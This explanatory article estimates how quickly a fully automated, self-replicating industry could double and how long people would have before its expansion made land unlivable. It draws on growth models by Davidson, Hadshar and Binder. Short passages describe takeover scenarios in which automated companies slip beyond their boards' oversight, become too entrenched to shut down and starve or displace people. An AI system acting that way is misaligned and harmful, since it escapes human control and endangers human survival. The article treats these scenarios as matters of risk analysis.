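# How Fast Self-Replicating Robotic Industry Could Double, and How Much Time Humans Would Have

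## What is being estimated, and how doubling works

A self-replicating industry is a network of mines, factories, power plants, computers and robots that together can make more of every part of the network. Human industry already comes close to this, with people supplying the labor. If AI and machines supplied the labor instead, the network could turn its output into more mines, factories and robots, and keep growing until something other than a labor shortage stopped it. Some researchers in AI safety think such growth could kill people without anyone intending it, because industry and people need the same land, water and air. The danger depends largely on whether people would have years or only weeks between noticing the expansion and being unable to survive it.

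Most of the answer is arithmetic, but people disagree about which numbers to put into it and what "noticing" and "unable to live" should mean.

### A network that makes more of itself

People who study self-replicating robots mostly have in mind a network of machines rather than one machine that builds a copy of itself. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Hadshar, describes many kinds of machines spread over a set of factories, each producing parts for machines that produce parts for other machines. The set can therefore reproduce even though no single member can. Few of these machines need to look like people, and the network includes self-driving excavators as well as humanoid robots.

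Engineers describe how complete such a network is by its closure, the share of its own parts, materials, energy and instructions that it can supply itself. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), the report of a summer study that designed a self-copying factory for the Moon, gives a simple test. For parts, the test is whether the factory could have made every one of its components, down to the last. For energy, it is whether the factory can generate enough in the right form, and for information, whether it can direct all the work.

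A system can pass most of this test and still fail to reproduce. NASA cites studies of manufacturing in space that put attainable closure at 90 to 96 percent. It calls the remainder "vitamin parts", which are light but hard to make, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. An industry at 96 percent closure cannot grow faster for long than deliveries of the other 4 percent do. Closing the last few percent also takes much more raw material. The NASA team calculated that a lunar factory could reach more than 90 percent closure in chemical elements by processing 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product. Full closure would take 45 kilograms for a factory designed around 18 common elements, and nearly 3,000 for one that used the 84 elements in the team's estimate based on American industry.

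The NASA team also asked whether a factory could make enough of each part and make them fast enough. Even an industry that could make all of its own parts might take a century to do it.

Existing industry is evidence that full closure is possible on Earth. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) quotes the engineer Friedman on the factories of the United States, which as a system can plainly make more of their own kind, "or where else did they come from?" The book also points to Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit, which took in iron ore, limestone, coal and rubber and made its own steel, glass, tires and engines. The Rouge is a weaker example than it looks, because its final products were cars and tractors, which can't build a steel mill. It does show how much of a supply chain one site can hold.

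Even a fully closed industry takes in ore and energy from its surroundings, as Freitas and Merkle stress, so its growth matters to anyone living there.

An obvious objection to the example of American factories is that people run them. Freitas and Merkle reply that an economy producing all of its own physical structure counts as self-replicating whoever controls it. That seems fine as a definition, but how fast such an economy can grow depends heavily on whether it needs people to run it.

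### Why everything depends on full automation

Full automation means that AI and machines can do every task that production needs, so human labor no longer limits output. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) explains that however cheaply factories can make machines and tools, they cannot make workers. If the number of factories doubled tomorrow, there would be nobody to staff the new ones. This is why today's economy consumes about four-fifths of what it produces and uses most of the rest to replace things that have worn out. Once robots and computer chips can do the work of people, industry can produce its own labor, and every input to production can grow together.

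AI that could only think would not make industrial output compound. Davidson and Hadshar describe an early stage in which AI systems tell human manual workers what to do moment by moment and plan whole firms around them. Output rises, perhaps by a lot, and then levels off, because human workers can only become so efficient and their number stays roughly fixed. Compounding starts when robots do the physical work in the factories that build them.

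"Full" here covers only the work that production needs, so people could go on being babysitters, singers and lawyers without slowing the growth of steel mills. But it must cover all of that work, because even a small gap can hold back everything else. The economists Jones and Tonetti call this a problem of "weak links". When tasks depend on one another, the tasks that improve most slowly limit total output, however fast the others improve.

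How much a gap in automation would matter depends on whether displaced workers can fill it. Binder considers a case where one task in 20 still needs a human. Everyone whose job was automated could move to that task, so production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people. That is a little more than four doublings, a very large expansion but perhaps not enough to make the planet unlivable. The calculation assumes that displaced workers can do the remaining work and will move to where it is. The extra workers would not help much if the skill took ten years to learn.

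Whether full automation will arrive, and when, is a separate question. The estimates of growth are conditional on it.

### The arithmetic of doubling

If an industry reinvests its output, a larger industry adds more in a year than a smaller one, in proportion to its size. Growth of this kind is exponential. An industry of starting size S reaches the size S × e^(λt) after t years, where λ (lambda) is the continuous growth rate per year and e is about 2.718. Setting that expression equal to twice S and solving for t gives the doubling time, the time in which the industry grows to twice its size:

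doubling time = 0.693 / λ

The number 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. When growth is slow, λ is close to the yearly percentage growth reported in economic news. For example, an economy that grows 3 percent a year has a λ of 0.0296 and doubles in about 23 years. The gap widens as growth speeds up. An industry with a λ of 0.693 doubles in one year, so it grows by 100 percent that year, not 69 percent.

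The second formula turns a doubling time into a date:

elapsed time = doubling time × log2(final size ÷ starting size)

The number of doublings an industry needs is the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which it has to grow. Eight is 2 × 2 × 2, so log2(8) is 3, and an industry that has to grow eightfold needs three doublings.

Suppose that solar panels, factories and data centers cover 1 percent of a plain and that the area they cover keeps doubling. Their share rises to 2 percent, then 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. After these six doublings, more than a third of the plain is still open, but the industry covers the rest before the seventh doubling ends, since log2(100) is about 6.64. Covering the whole plain takes about six years and eight months if the area doubles every year, or about 46 days if it doubles every week.

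The end of this process is hard to judge intuitively. One doubling before the plain is full, half of it is still empty, so the industry covers as much land in the last doubling as in its entire history up to then. Three doublings before the end, seven-eighths of the plain is empty, and a person judging only by the view might reasonably think there was plenty of time.

Some input errors matter more than others. If the true doubling time is twice the estimate, the elapsed time is also twice as long. The starting and final sizes enter only through a logarithm, so a tenfold error in either one changes the answer by 3.3 doublings. That is about a tenth of a run of thirty doublings, but half of the 6.6 doublings of the plain.

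Both formulas assume that the doubling time stays the same. If it changes, the total time is the sum of the individual doubling times. For example, if better technology makes each doubling take four-fifths as long as the one before, seven doublings take just under four times as long as the first, instead of seven times. Doublings can also get longer, for instance as good ore runs out. Trammell and Korinek's *Economic growth under transformative AI* surveys the outcomes that standard growth models allow, including a fall in the growth rate, a permanent rise to a new steady rate, a rate that rises without end, and growth so fast that output becomes infinite in finite time. No physical industry could reach infinite output, but one might follow the early part of that path.

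### The two ends of the warning interval

The warning interval is the time between when people notice industry displacing them and when they can no longer live where they are. Neither moment has an agreed definition, and the choice of definitions can change the estimated interval more than any refinement of the growth rate.

"Noticeable" may mean a change in a statistic, such as an odd rise in the electricity that automated firms use. It may also mean a local eviction, such as a farm or town losing its land to a solar plant, or a change in the landscape that is obvious to everyone. These need not come in that order, since one farmer can lose a lease long before any national statistic changes.

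People may also have a warning interval, possibly a long one, and be unable to use it because they notice a change without understanding it. Critch's essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes automated companies that trade with one another and need nothing from outside. For years they sell people wonderful goods at very low prices, and even their own boards cannot tell whether the companies still serve human interests. By the time people are certain that they do not, the facilities are too well defended and too important to basic needs for anyone to shut them down. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen run down only after that.

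"Unlivable" may refer to one region or to the whole planet. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario that progresses from one to the other. In more and more regions, covering farmland with solar panels pays better than growing food, so food supplies shrink. Eventually the world gives up agriculture, and within a few years most of the remaining people die of starvation or other side effects of the machine economy. In this scenario, people in the first regions affected have much less time than humanity as a whole.

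People could survive even if the planet became unlivable. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* considers AI systems that care very slightly about human survival. Such systems might destroy the biosphere, even boil the oceans, and keep people alive in shelters, because shelters would take fewer resources than preserving the Earth. When calculating how much time humans would have, it makes sense to call a place unlivable if people could survive there only in such shelters. Growth rates can't be used to predict whether anyone would build the shelters, because that depends on motives.

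A hypothetical example shows how much the definitions matter. Suppose a region becomes unlivable when industry covers half of it. If people notice the industry when it covers 0.01 percent of the region, because someone is monitoring land-use data, they have 12.3 doublings left. If they notice at 10 percent, because the landscape has visibly changed, they have 2.3. With a one-year doubling time, that leaves them about twelve years in the first case and a little over two in the second. With a one-week doubling time, it leaves them 86 days and 16 days.

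Changing the end point has a similar effect. If industry fills one region with a hundredth of the world's land and then spreads at the same pace, the world as a whole is still 6.6 doublings from full. People elsewhere would be warned by seeing what happened in the first region.

### The estimates, in order

Getting from these definitions to a number of years or weeks takes five estimates.

1. The doubling time now, meaning the speed at which a fully automated industry could grow with machines and methods that already exist.
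2. The time to reach that speed. Today's economy has few robots and produces mostly consumer goods and services, so it would first have to build the new industry from its own output. The second part of Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* treats this as an autonomous sector that the old economy feeds with investment until the new sector outgrows it.
3. The possible speed-up. Better technology could shorten the doubling time, and so could plain redesign: a mine without miners, to take an example from *The AI Industrial Explosion*, has no need to buy them lunch or put cabs on its trucks.
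4. The number of doublings available between the industry's size at the start and the size at which people can no longer live beside it.
5. The reasons for stopping. Materials might run short, governments might forbid further building, or the growth might move off the Earth.

Space engineers studied parts of this problem first. In *Self-replicating systems*, written at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in 1980, the year of the summer study on the lunar factory, Vontiesenhausen and Darbro worked out the mathematics of exponential growth for such machines. Growth economists started from the question of how automation affects output, and *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) weighs nine arguments against a tenfold acceleration in growth. The most direct attempts to estimate a doubling time for automated industry are recent. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research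 organization Forethought made one in 2025, and Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, made another in 2026.

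## Calculating the doubling time from today's production data

The simplest way to estimate a doubling time is to calculate how long a machine takes to earn back its own cost. Davidson and Hadshar do this for factories and for a humanoid robot in their note for Forethought. In both cases, they assume that physical technology stays as it is today and that AI can do any amount of thinking cheaply.

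### Two quick estimates

A factory with $1 billion of buildings and equipment that adds $1 billion of value a year could replace itself in a year if that value took the form of more buildings and equipment. For US manufacturing, Davidson and Hadshar give $2.6bn of value added in 2022 and $5.4bn of physical capital. Both figures must be in trillions, since private industry in the United States holds about $27 trillion of physical capital. The error doesn't affect the ratio, and dividing 5.4 by 2.6 gives a doubling time of a little over two years.

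This two-year figure is a payback time. The doubling time is shorter because the first new factories would start producing long before the two years were up. If all the factories continuously reinvested their output, the growth rate λ would be 2.6/5.4, or 0.48 a year, and the doubling time would be 1.4 years. If 7 percent of the capital wore out each year, λ would fall to 0.41 and the doubling time would rise to 1.7 years.

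Davidson and Hadshar start with the two-year figure and then adjust it. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, which slows growth, but they think this matters little because companies in a hurry have built very large ones faster. The ratio also leaves out labor, which is very roughly half the cost of making capital goods. Robots would probably cost less than human workers, and automated factories could run through the night, so they expect the gain from longer hours to outweigh the cost of the robots. They also think AI could run factories so much better that the doubling time would fall by a factor of two to four, which brings their estimate to about a year or less.

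The last correction has the largest effect and the least support. Davidson and Hadshar start from a possible sixfold gain, with workers getting twice as much done and better-run firms tripling their output. They then reduce it to a two- to fourfold gain because nobody could build new factories fast enough to achieve the full gain.

The robot estimate starts from a US manual worker who earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that runs day and night works three times as many hours, and if it is also twice as productive per hour, it does $240,000 worth of work a year. At a price of $100,000, it pays for itself in five months.

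Five months is too short because a robot's price includes only a small charge for the factory that made it, whose cost the owners might spread over ten years. If the number of robots has to double every year, new factories must pay for themselves in about one year, and the charge rises tenfold. Building factories faster also costs more. A new factory now takes one or two years to build, and a five-month doubling would require building one in weeks. Davidson and Hadshar judge that both problems become small at a doubling time of around two years, so they raise the estimate to between one and two years. They then assume that half of a robot's cost today pays for human thinking, so they halve the estimate and again arrive at about a year or less.

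Both estimates come out near one year, but each depends on a factor of two or more that Davidson and Hadshar chose by judgment. They trust the robot estimate less. Their main text puts the first doubling time "on the order of a year", while their appendix ends with "a few years". For comparison, they note that the numbers of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars each doubled about every two years when demand was high. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double.

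### Following the whole supply chain

A machine factory buys steel, electricity and transport, so the mills, power plants and trucks that supply them have to double too. Damon Binder's calculation in *The AI Industrial Explosion* includes all of this capital. It is a fuller version of the factory estimate, not an independent check on it. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and Constantin Arnscheidt, who did early work on Binder's project, with suggesting the approach behind the factory estimate.

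Binder starts from input-output tables, which are official statistics on what each industry buys from every other industry to make its product. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and according to Binder, his projection was within a couple of percentage points. The American tables take years to compile, and the latest detailed set describes 2017.

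The calculation has five steps.

1. For each of 398 sectors, Binder takes from the tables how many dollars of every other sector's product go into one dollar of output. These numbers form a grid, or matrix, called A.
2. A second matrix, B, records the capital that each sector needs per dollar of yearly output, sorted by the kind of machine or structure. Binder adds public roads, water systems and power utilities to the private total, which raises it from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion.
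3. A third matrix, D, records how much of that capital each sector must replace every year. Equipment typically loses 10 to 20 percent of its value a year and structures 2 to 4 percent.
4. Household consumption and exports are set to zero, so that everything the economy makes goes back into production.
5. Binder then looks for the fastest rate at which all the sectors can grow together.

If x stands for the list of what every sector produces in a year, the condition is

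x = Ax + Dx + λBx

The left side is total output. The right side is the sum of the materials that production uses up, the replacements for worn-out capital, and the new capital that lets every sector grow at the rate λ. The Perron–Frobenius theorem, a result in algebra, guarantees that only one growth rate allows every sector to have a positive size, and that the sectors' relative sizes are fixed at that rate. It is called the Von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out how to calculate it.

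### A two-sector example

The same calculation fits on half a page if the economy has only two sectors. Suppose there is one kind of machine, which can work in either a workshop or a power plant.

- In a workshop, a machine builds one new machine a year and uses 10 units of energy to do it.
- In a power plant, a machine supplies 20 units of energy a year.
- A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

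Call the number of machines in workshops S and the number in power plants P. The plants must supply what the workshops use, so 20P = 10S, and P is half of S. The total stock of machines, K, is therefore 1.5 × S. The workshops build S machines a year, which is K/1.5, or 0.667 × K. Subtracting the 0.1 × K that wear out leaves

λ = 0.667 − 0.1 = 0.567

and a doubling time of 0.693/0.567, or about 1.2 years.

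The economy reaches this rate only with two-thirds of its machines in workshops and the rest in power plants. With 100 machines split this way, it gains machines at a rate of about 57 a year. If 90 were in workshops and 10 in power plants, there would be enough energy to build only 20 machines a year, and half of those would replace worn-out ones, leaving a gain of 10. With 50 in each, half of the generating capacity would be unused and the economy would gain 40 machines a year.

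If every machine in the example runs twice as many hours but wears out no faster, λ rises from 0.567 to 1.23, slightly more than double. If a machine in a power plant supplies only 10 units of energy instead of 20, the economy needs as many machines in power plants as in workshops. λ then falls to 0.40 and the doubling time rises to 1.7 years, even though the workshops are as productive as before.

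### The results for the American economy

Binder finds a λ of 0.61, or a doubling time of 1.1 years, with all 398 sectors included, labor treated as free, and plants running as they do today. The rate rises to 0.85 if every plant runs around the clock as in a wartime emergency, with normal stops for maintenance, and to 1.38 if no machine ever stops. The table shows these rates and how they fall as Binder adds further costs one at a time.

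| How plants run | λ, free labor | λ with robots and computing | λ with costlier mining and fuel | λ with construction lags | Final doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As today | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 1.5 years |
| Full capacity in existing shifts | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 1.3 years |
| Wartime, around the clock | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| Every hour of the week, no stops | 1.38 | 1.26 | 1.20 | 0.95 | 9 months |

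Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the last two rows. Operating hours could rise a lot, since construction currently runs about 40 hours a week and mining about 46. Robots could service machines faster than human crews, but furnaces would still need to cool and cutting tools would still go blunt.

The table assumes that machines wear out with age, not use, but this assumption doesn't matter much. Binder finds that if wear rose in step with output, λ would fall by about 0.025 in the wartime case and 0.09 in the nonstop case.

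Results for other rich countries are similar. Binder repeated the free-labor calculation for 18 of them, using coarser tables of 45 sectors. The usable results range from growth rates of 0.39 per year for Germany to 0.68 for France, or doubling times of about 1.8 to 1.0 years. For the United States, the coarser tables give 0.54 and the detailed tables give 0.61, because averaging unlike industries together hides some of the fast-growing ones. China, the largest manufacturer, is missing because Binder found no reliable data. He expects a somewhat higher rate there, since Chinese industry uses more labor and less capital.

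The capital data in the detailed American tables are also coarse. The tables record purchases for 398 sectors but capital holdings for only about 70 broader groups, so every sector in a group gets the same capital per dollar of output. This is unlikely to change a doubling time of one year to ten years, but it is a reason not to rely on the second decimal place.

### The cost of robots and computing

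Labor would not be free, because industry would have to build the robots and computers that replaced people. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder values a robot's work at $30 an hour for all 8,760 hours of the year, or about $260,000. A robot that costs $30,000 pays for itself in six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar's robot does work of almost the same value but takes five months to pay for itself, almost entirely because it costs $100,000.

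For computing, Binder uses a server with eight AI chips, which costs about $425,000 including its share of the data center. In 2020, Joe Carlsmith estimated how much computing would match a human brain, and Binder uses his central figure of one petaFLOP per second, or a million billion calculations per second. One server delivers about 30 times that. Since people work about 2,000 hours a year and the server runs continuously, it could replace around 130 workers. Binder gives a payback time of about a week, but his figures imply about 17 days if each worker costs $70,000 a year. The discrepancy doesn't affect λ because the growth model uses the underlying figures rather than the payback time.

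These payback times are far shorter than the economy's doubling time because robots and computers are a small part of what the economy has to build. In the fastest-growing mix of sectors, robot manufacturing accounts for 1.4 percent of output and data centers for 0.5 percent, compared with 19.5 percent for construction and 17.1 percent for machinery. A robot may earn its price in six weeks, but the buildings and machines it works with take much longer to replace themselves. Adding robots and computing at Binder's central prices lowers λ only from 0.85 to 0.79 in the wartime case.

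If both cost ten times as much, λ falls to 0.46 and the doubling time rises from about 11 months to 18. In an essay for general readers, Binder writes that a tenfold increase would not affect growth significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a fall of about two-fifths in the growth rate. The computing estimate could also be off by more than a factor of ten, since Carlsmith's plausible range covers four orders of magnitude. Computing a hundred times as expensive as the central estimate would slow growth much more. Binder accepts that very inefficient AI would slow growth a lot, but expects the problem to pass quickly because the cost of running AI at a given level of ability has been falling fast.

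### Worse ores, less oil and the switch to electricity

An economy that keeps doubling has to mine poorer ores. If a tonne of ore contains half as much metal, producing the same amount of metal requires processing twice as much rock, and Binder assumes that the capital needed for mining rises in proportion.

Copper is the most important case. Average mined ore held about 2 percent copper in 1900 and holds about 0.5 percent today. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's stock of buildings and machines would require mining roughly that amount again, about 800 million tonnes. Binder estimates that the grade would then fall to 0.37 percent and that mining a tonne of copper would take 1.4 times as much capital as it does today. For an economy ten times today's size, the grade would be about 0.15 percent, and mining a tonne would take 3.3 times as much capital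 as today.

Below a copper ore grade of roughly 0.1 percent, the copper atoms are mostly inside the crystals of ordinary rock, and extracting them might take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Industry would probably switch to aluminum well before grades fell that low. An aluminum wire needs about 1.6 times the cross-section of a copper one to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much, and aluminum makes up about 8 percent of the Earth's crust.

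Metals hardly slow the first few doublings. Binder finds that realistic increases in the cost of mining them would lower λ by only about 0.02, partly because industry needs iron more than any other metal, and iron ore is plentiful.

Recoverable oil, however, would run out before the economy reached five times its present size, or 2.3 doublings. The world has burned about 1,570 billion barrels, and roughly 1,500 billion recoverable barrels remain. Binder attributes about a third of past consumption to building the capital that exists today. Building the same amount again would take perhaps 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, including what the economy burned in the meantime, and reaching five times today's size would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion. Natural gas could support an economy about eight to ten times the present size, and coal a far larger one, but burning that much coal would be disastrous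 for the climate.

Fast growth would therefore soon need another source of energy, and solar and nuclear plants take more capital to build than the fossil-fuel system they would replace. Binder's first model, at wartime running hours and before construction lags, gives these rates:

| Energy supply | λ | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Today's fossil-based system | 0.79 | 11 months |
| The same, with oil and gas five times as capital-intensive | 0.58 | 14 months |
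| Nuclear, at projected 2030 costs | 0.50 | 17 months |
| Solar with four hours of batteries, at projected 2030 costs | 0.45 | 18 months |
| Solar with four hours of batteries, at 2023 costs | 0.37 | 22 months |

Four hours of storage will not power a factory through the night, as Binder acknowledges, so the solar rows are optimistic unless much of industry shuts down at dusk.

The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* reconsiders the problem for an economy that has already eliminated offices and other things that only human workers need. With present fuels, the maximum λ is 1.15. With electricity from today's utility-scale solar panels instead, the maximum falls to 0.48, a doubling time of about 17 months.

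Electricity is by far the slowest part of that economy to reproduce. The solar plants take nearly 1.6 years to produce enough to replace themselves, counting everything that goes into building them, while machine-tool factories take about a month. Other industries would have to wait for power, however fast they could copy themselves. Weaker power plants also slowed the whole economy this way in the two-sector example.

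Binder's two solar calculations are not fully consistent. The first gives a λ of 0.61 for solar panels without batteries at 2023 costs. The later one assumes a leaner economy, which should grow faster, but it gives slower growth. Still, nearly all the doubling times for an economy running on today's kinds of clean power lie between one and two years, and Binder summarizes them as closer to two. Much faster growth would need a redesigned power system, such as thin solar panels built to last only a year.

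### Construction lags

Steel and machinery committed to a new factory produce nothing until the factory is finished. A two-year wait loses little growth in an economy that grows 3 percent a year, but in one that doubles every ten months, the same materials used elsewhere could have multiplied more than fivefold in that time.

Imagine an economy with one kind of capital, K, that produces new capital worth a × K a year. If new capital started work at once, the growth rate would simply be a. Suppose instead that it takes τ years (the Greek letter tau) to install. The capital that starts work today was then made τ years ago, by the smaller stock that existed at that time:

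growth of K at time t = a × K(t − τ)

If K grows exponentially at the rate λ, its growth at time t is λ × K(t), and the stock τ years earlier was K(t) × e^(−λτ). Putting both into the equation and dividing by K(t) gives

λ = a × e^(−λτ)

The unknown λ appears on both sides because the same lag reduces growth more when growth is faster. We can solve the equation by guessing a value for λ, putting it in on the right, and using the result as the next guess. With a = 0.8 and a lag of half a year, a first guess of 0.8 gives 0.536, then 0.612, 0.589 and 0.596, and the guesses settle at 0.594. The half-year lag lengthens the doubling time from 10.4 months to 14. A two-year lag would reduce λ to 0.377 and lengthen the doubling time to 22 months.

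Lags matter more as machines become more productive. If capital were ten times as productive (a = 8), the economy would double about once a month without any lag. With a half-year lag, λ is only 2.4 and each doubling takes three and a half months, so the tenfold improvement makes growth only about four times as fast. An industry that doubled in weeks would therefore also have to install new equipment in weeks or less.

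For the first model, Binder assumes an average lag of six months for structures and one month for equipment. Most factories now take one to two years to build, but Tesla finished its plant in Shanghai in 168 days. The average part of a building sits unused for only about half the construction period, because builders keep installing parts until just before it opens. A six-month average lag therefore corresponds to roughly a year of construction, which seems reasonable for an economy trying to grow quickly. Even with a two-year average lag for structures and no lag for equipment, λ is 0.49 in the wartime case.

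The combined figure of 0.59 is probably too high for an economy that has stopped burning fossil fuels. Binder doubles the capital intensity of mining and fuel extraction to account for both poorer ores and a more expensive energy supply, which lowers λ only from 0.79 to 0.70. But his calculation for solar power with batteries gives 0.45. By the one-sector formula, a lag that lowers 0.70 to 0.59 would lower 0.45 to about 0.40, which is a doubling time of about 21 months.

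### Redesigning production with methods that already exist

The calculation so far assumes that every sector uses its 2017 methods, with robots in place of people. Those methods suited a world where labor was expensive and capital was cheap to hold for decades. In the third part of the series, Binder asks how much faster industry could grow if it chose differently among methods that people have already used. He starts from a λ of 0.68, which assumes that automated firms face no regulatory delays and build as quickly as the fastest builders do today.

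The first change is to remove whatever exists only for human workers, such as offices, payroll departments and locker rooms. Removing offices saves the most. Binder trusts this change more than the others, and it raises λ to 0.88.

AI could also raise output through better management. Within a typical manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity gets about 50 percent more output from the same inputs than the average plant. Binder assumes that AI could close about a third of that gap, because only about a third of the variation comes from things AI could supply, such as good management and research. The effect on growth is modest because about half of the improvement saves labor, which robots have already made cheap.

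Equipment could also be less durable. If the economy doubles every year, it grows about a billionfold over the life of a 30-year machine, so the machine is an insignificant part of industry for nearly all of its life. Building cheaper equipment that wears out sooner makes more sense. Binder considers this change less certain than the first two. The upper estimates of how much capital could be saved on each kind of equipment are engineering guesses by the AI model Claude, not based on measurements.

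Finally, industry could use more labor and less machinery. Binder calculates that robots and computing would do a worker's job for about 8 percent of today's wage, so it would be profitable to use more robots with simpler equipment. Economists have measured how firms respond to small changes in wages, but applying their results to a 92 percent fall is a long extrapolation, and Binder warns readers not to take the resulting numbers too seriously.

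Historical data provide a more direct way to study that last change. American industry in 1947 used more workers and less capital, and with labor treated as free, its maximum growth rate was more than twice that of 2017. Binder therefore lets an optimizing program choose the cheapest method for each product from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 or 2017. Only 97 of the 398 sectors make products similar enough to compare with those of earlier years, and all robots and computers must come from the 2017 economy. Choosing an old method also means accepting everything that went with it, so a 1972 aluminum smelter comes with the construction methods and law firms of that year.

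| Methods in use | λ | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 methods, fastest construction | 0.68 | 12 months |
| Without offices and other human needs | 0.88 | 9 months |
| With all four changes | 1.28 to 1.41 | 6 to 6.5 months |
| No human needs, plus older methods for the most comparable goods | 1.12 | 7 months |
| Older methods for all 97 sectors, plus the first three changes | 1.69 to 1.84 | 4.5 to 5 months |

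Binder's central estimate is a λ between 1 and 2, or a doubling time of four to eight months. Of the faster results in the table, 1.12 has the best support. To calculate it, Binder compared goods by physical measures, such as tonnes and kilowatt-hours, and made only one other adjustment, which was to remove human needs. The highest rates depend on comparisons between machinery from different decades, which he could make only with inflation-adjusted prices. They also depend on applying modern differences in management to old factories, which he considers the most uncertain step in that calculation.

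None of these rates includes a switch to clean energy, and Binder did not recalculate how quickly the redesigned industry would use up its resources. The leaner economy, whose growth rate fell from 1.15 to 0.48 on solar power, already excluded spending on offices. Four to eight months is therefore a reasonable estimate for an industry that still has oil and gas to burn. With today's solar panels, the same industry would probably double about every year and a half.

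### Prices and maximums

It is easy to mistake a sum of money for a quantity of goods when using these numbers, especially the robot estimate. A robot does $240,000 worth of work a year only while that work sells at human wages. Once there were hundreds of millions of robots, the price of their work would fall and the payback time in dollars would get longer, even if each robot worked as fast as before. And $240,000 can't buy two more robots if the factories that make them are already full.

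Input-output tables avoid much of this problem even though their entries are in dollars. If the price of energy doubled in the two-sector economy, the energy in each machine would cost twice as much and the output of each power plant would be worth twice as much. But a workshop would still need 10 units of energy per machine, so λ would still be 0.567. The method fails when the dollars do not correspond to any fixed amount of goods. Ireland has the highest growth rate in Binder's international comparison, 1.14, because multinational companies report profits there that they earned with factories in other countries. Binder also does not convert the results into GDP growth, because prices would change drastically when machines made almost everything.

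The second mistake is to read the Von Neumann growth rate as a forecast. It is the maximum rate an economy could sustain if it had exactly the right mix of sectors and put all of its output back into growth. Binder calls the one-year figure conservative because it assumes no new technology, but it is not conservative about how people would use existing technology. Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder for a Forethought podcast, and one reader who liked the work commented that it shows an industrial explosion is possible but "say[s] very little about its likelihood".

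The calculation also leaves out the transition from today's economy, which takes several years in Binder's model in *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Growth would stay below the maximum as long as people consumed part of what industry made.

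## How long today's economy would take to reach that speed

A doubling time of about a year applies to an economy that already consists mainly of machine shops, metal works, construction and power plants. Automating today's economy would not give it that mix of industries. A restaurant run by robots, for example, would still make meals, which can't be used to expand industry. The few sectors that make machines and materials would have to expand themselves before they could expand everything else.

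In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates how long this would take, first with a single equation and then with a model of 71 sectors.

### One equation for the first doubling

Suppose investors set up an autonomous sector, a group of factories in which robots build more robots and more factories. The sector reinvests everything it makes, so it grows at the Von Neumann growth rate λ. The rest of the economy produces a constant output of Y a year and sends a share s of it to the new sector as investment. If K is the sector's capital, then

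growth of K = λK + sY

The first term is what the sector builds for itself and the second is what it receives from outside. If it starts with nothing, its capital after t years is

K = (sY/λ) × (e^(λt) − 1)

Total output has doubled when the new sector produces as much as the whole old economy. If one unit of yearly output takes k units of capital, this happens when K reaches kY. Putting kY into the equation and solving for t gives

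first doubling = (1/λ) × ln(1 + λk/s)

American businesses and households invest about 18 percent of GDP, including about 13 percent of GDP in structures, equipment and housing. Binder treats 13 percent as a rough upper limit on s, since most other things the economy makes would not be useful to the autonomous sector. With λ at 0.6 and k at 3, roughly the American ratio, λk/s is 13.8 and the first doubling takes 4.5 years. If investors divert only 0.1 percent of GDP, λk/s is 1,800 and the first doubling takes 12.5 years. Binder's own figures are about five and twelve years.

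Cutting the investment to less than a hundredth therefore delays the first doubling by only eight years. Each halving of s delays it by at most one of the sector's doubling times, because the sector needs about one more doubling to make up for the smaller start. Even at 13 percent, outside investment supplies only about a fifth of the capital that the sector has when total output doubles, and the sector builds the rest.

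Using today's k somewhat overstates the time. A sector that grows at 0.6 a year purely by reinvesting must produce at least 0.6 units of new capital a year for each unit it owns, so its k can't be more than about 1.7. With k at 1.7, the first doubling takes 3.6 years at 13 percent and 11.5 years at 0.1 percent. But the equation also understates the time, because it assumes that any dollar of investment can become exactly the capital the new sector needs.

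### The 71-sector model

A maker of machine tools can supply only as many as its plant can produce, however much investors offer. Binder's larger model includes such limits for 71 sectors, because solving it for all 398 would take too long. An imaginary planner decides at every moment how much of each sector's capacity to use and what new capital to build. The planner may leave factories idle but must keep supplying households with everything they consume today, and foreign trade stays at its present level.

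Sectors grow at such different rates that no single date marks the doubling of the economy. Binder uses the output of utilities, which supply electricity and gas, as the best single measure, because every other sector needs energy and energy grows more slowly than anything else important for growth. The table shows how many years after full automation energy output reaches each size, assuming new capital starts producing immediately.

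| Labor and running hours | Twice today's output | Four times | Eight times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labor, today's hours | 4.1 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| Robots and computers at their cost, today's hours | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Robots and computers at their cost, around the clock | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

In the last row, the first doubling takes 2.4 years, the second 1.4 and the third 1.1. By then the economy has nearly the ideal mix of sectors, which would double in just under a year in this model. An economy with that mix from the start would complete three doublings in 2.9 years, so the rebuilding adds about two years. At today's running hours it adds nearly four. Either way, later doublings are as fast as they would have been without the delay.

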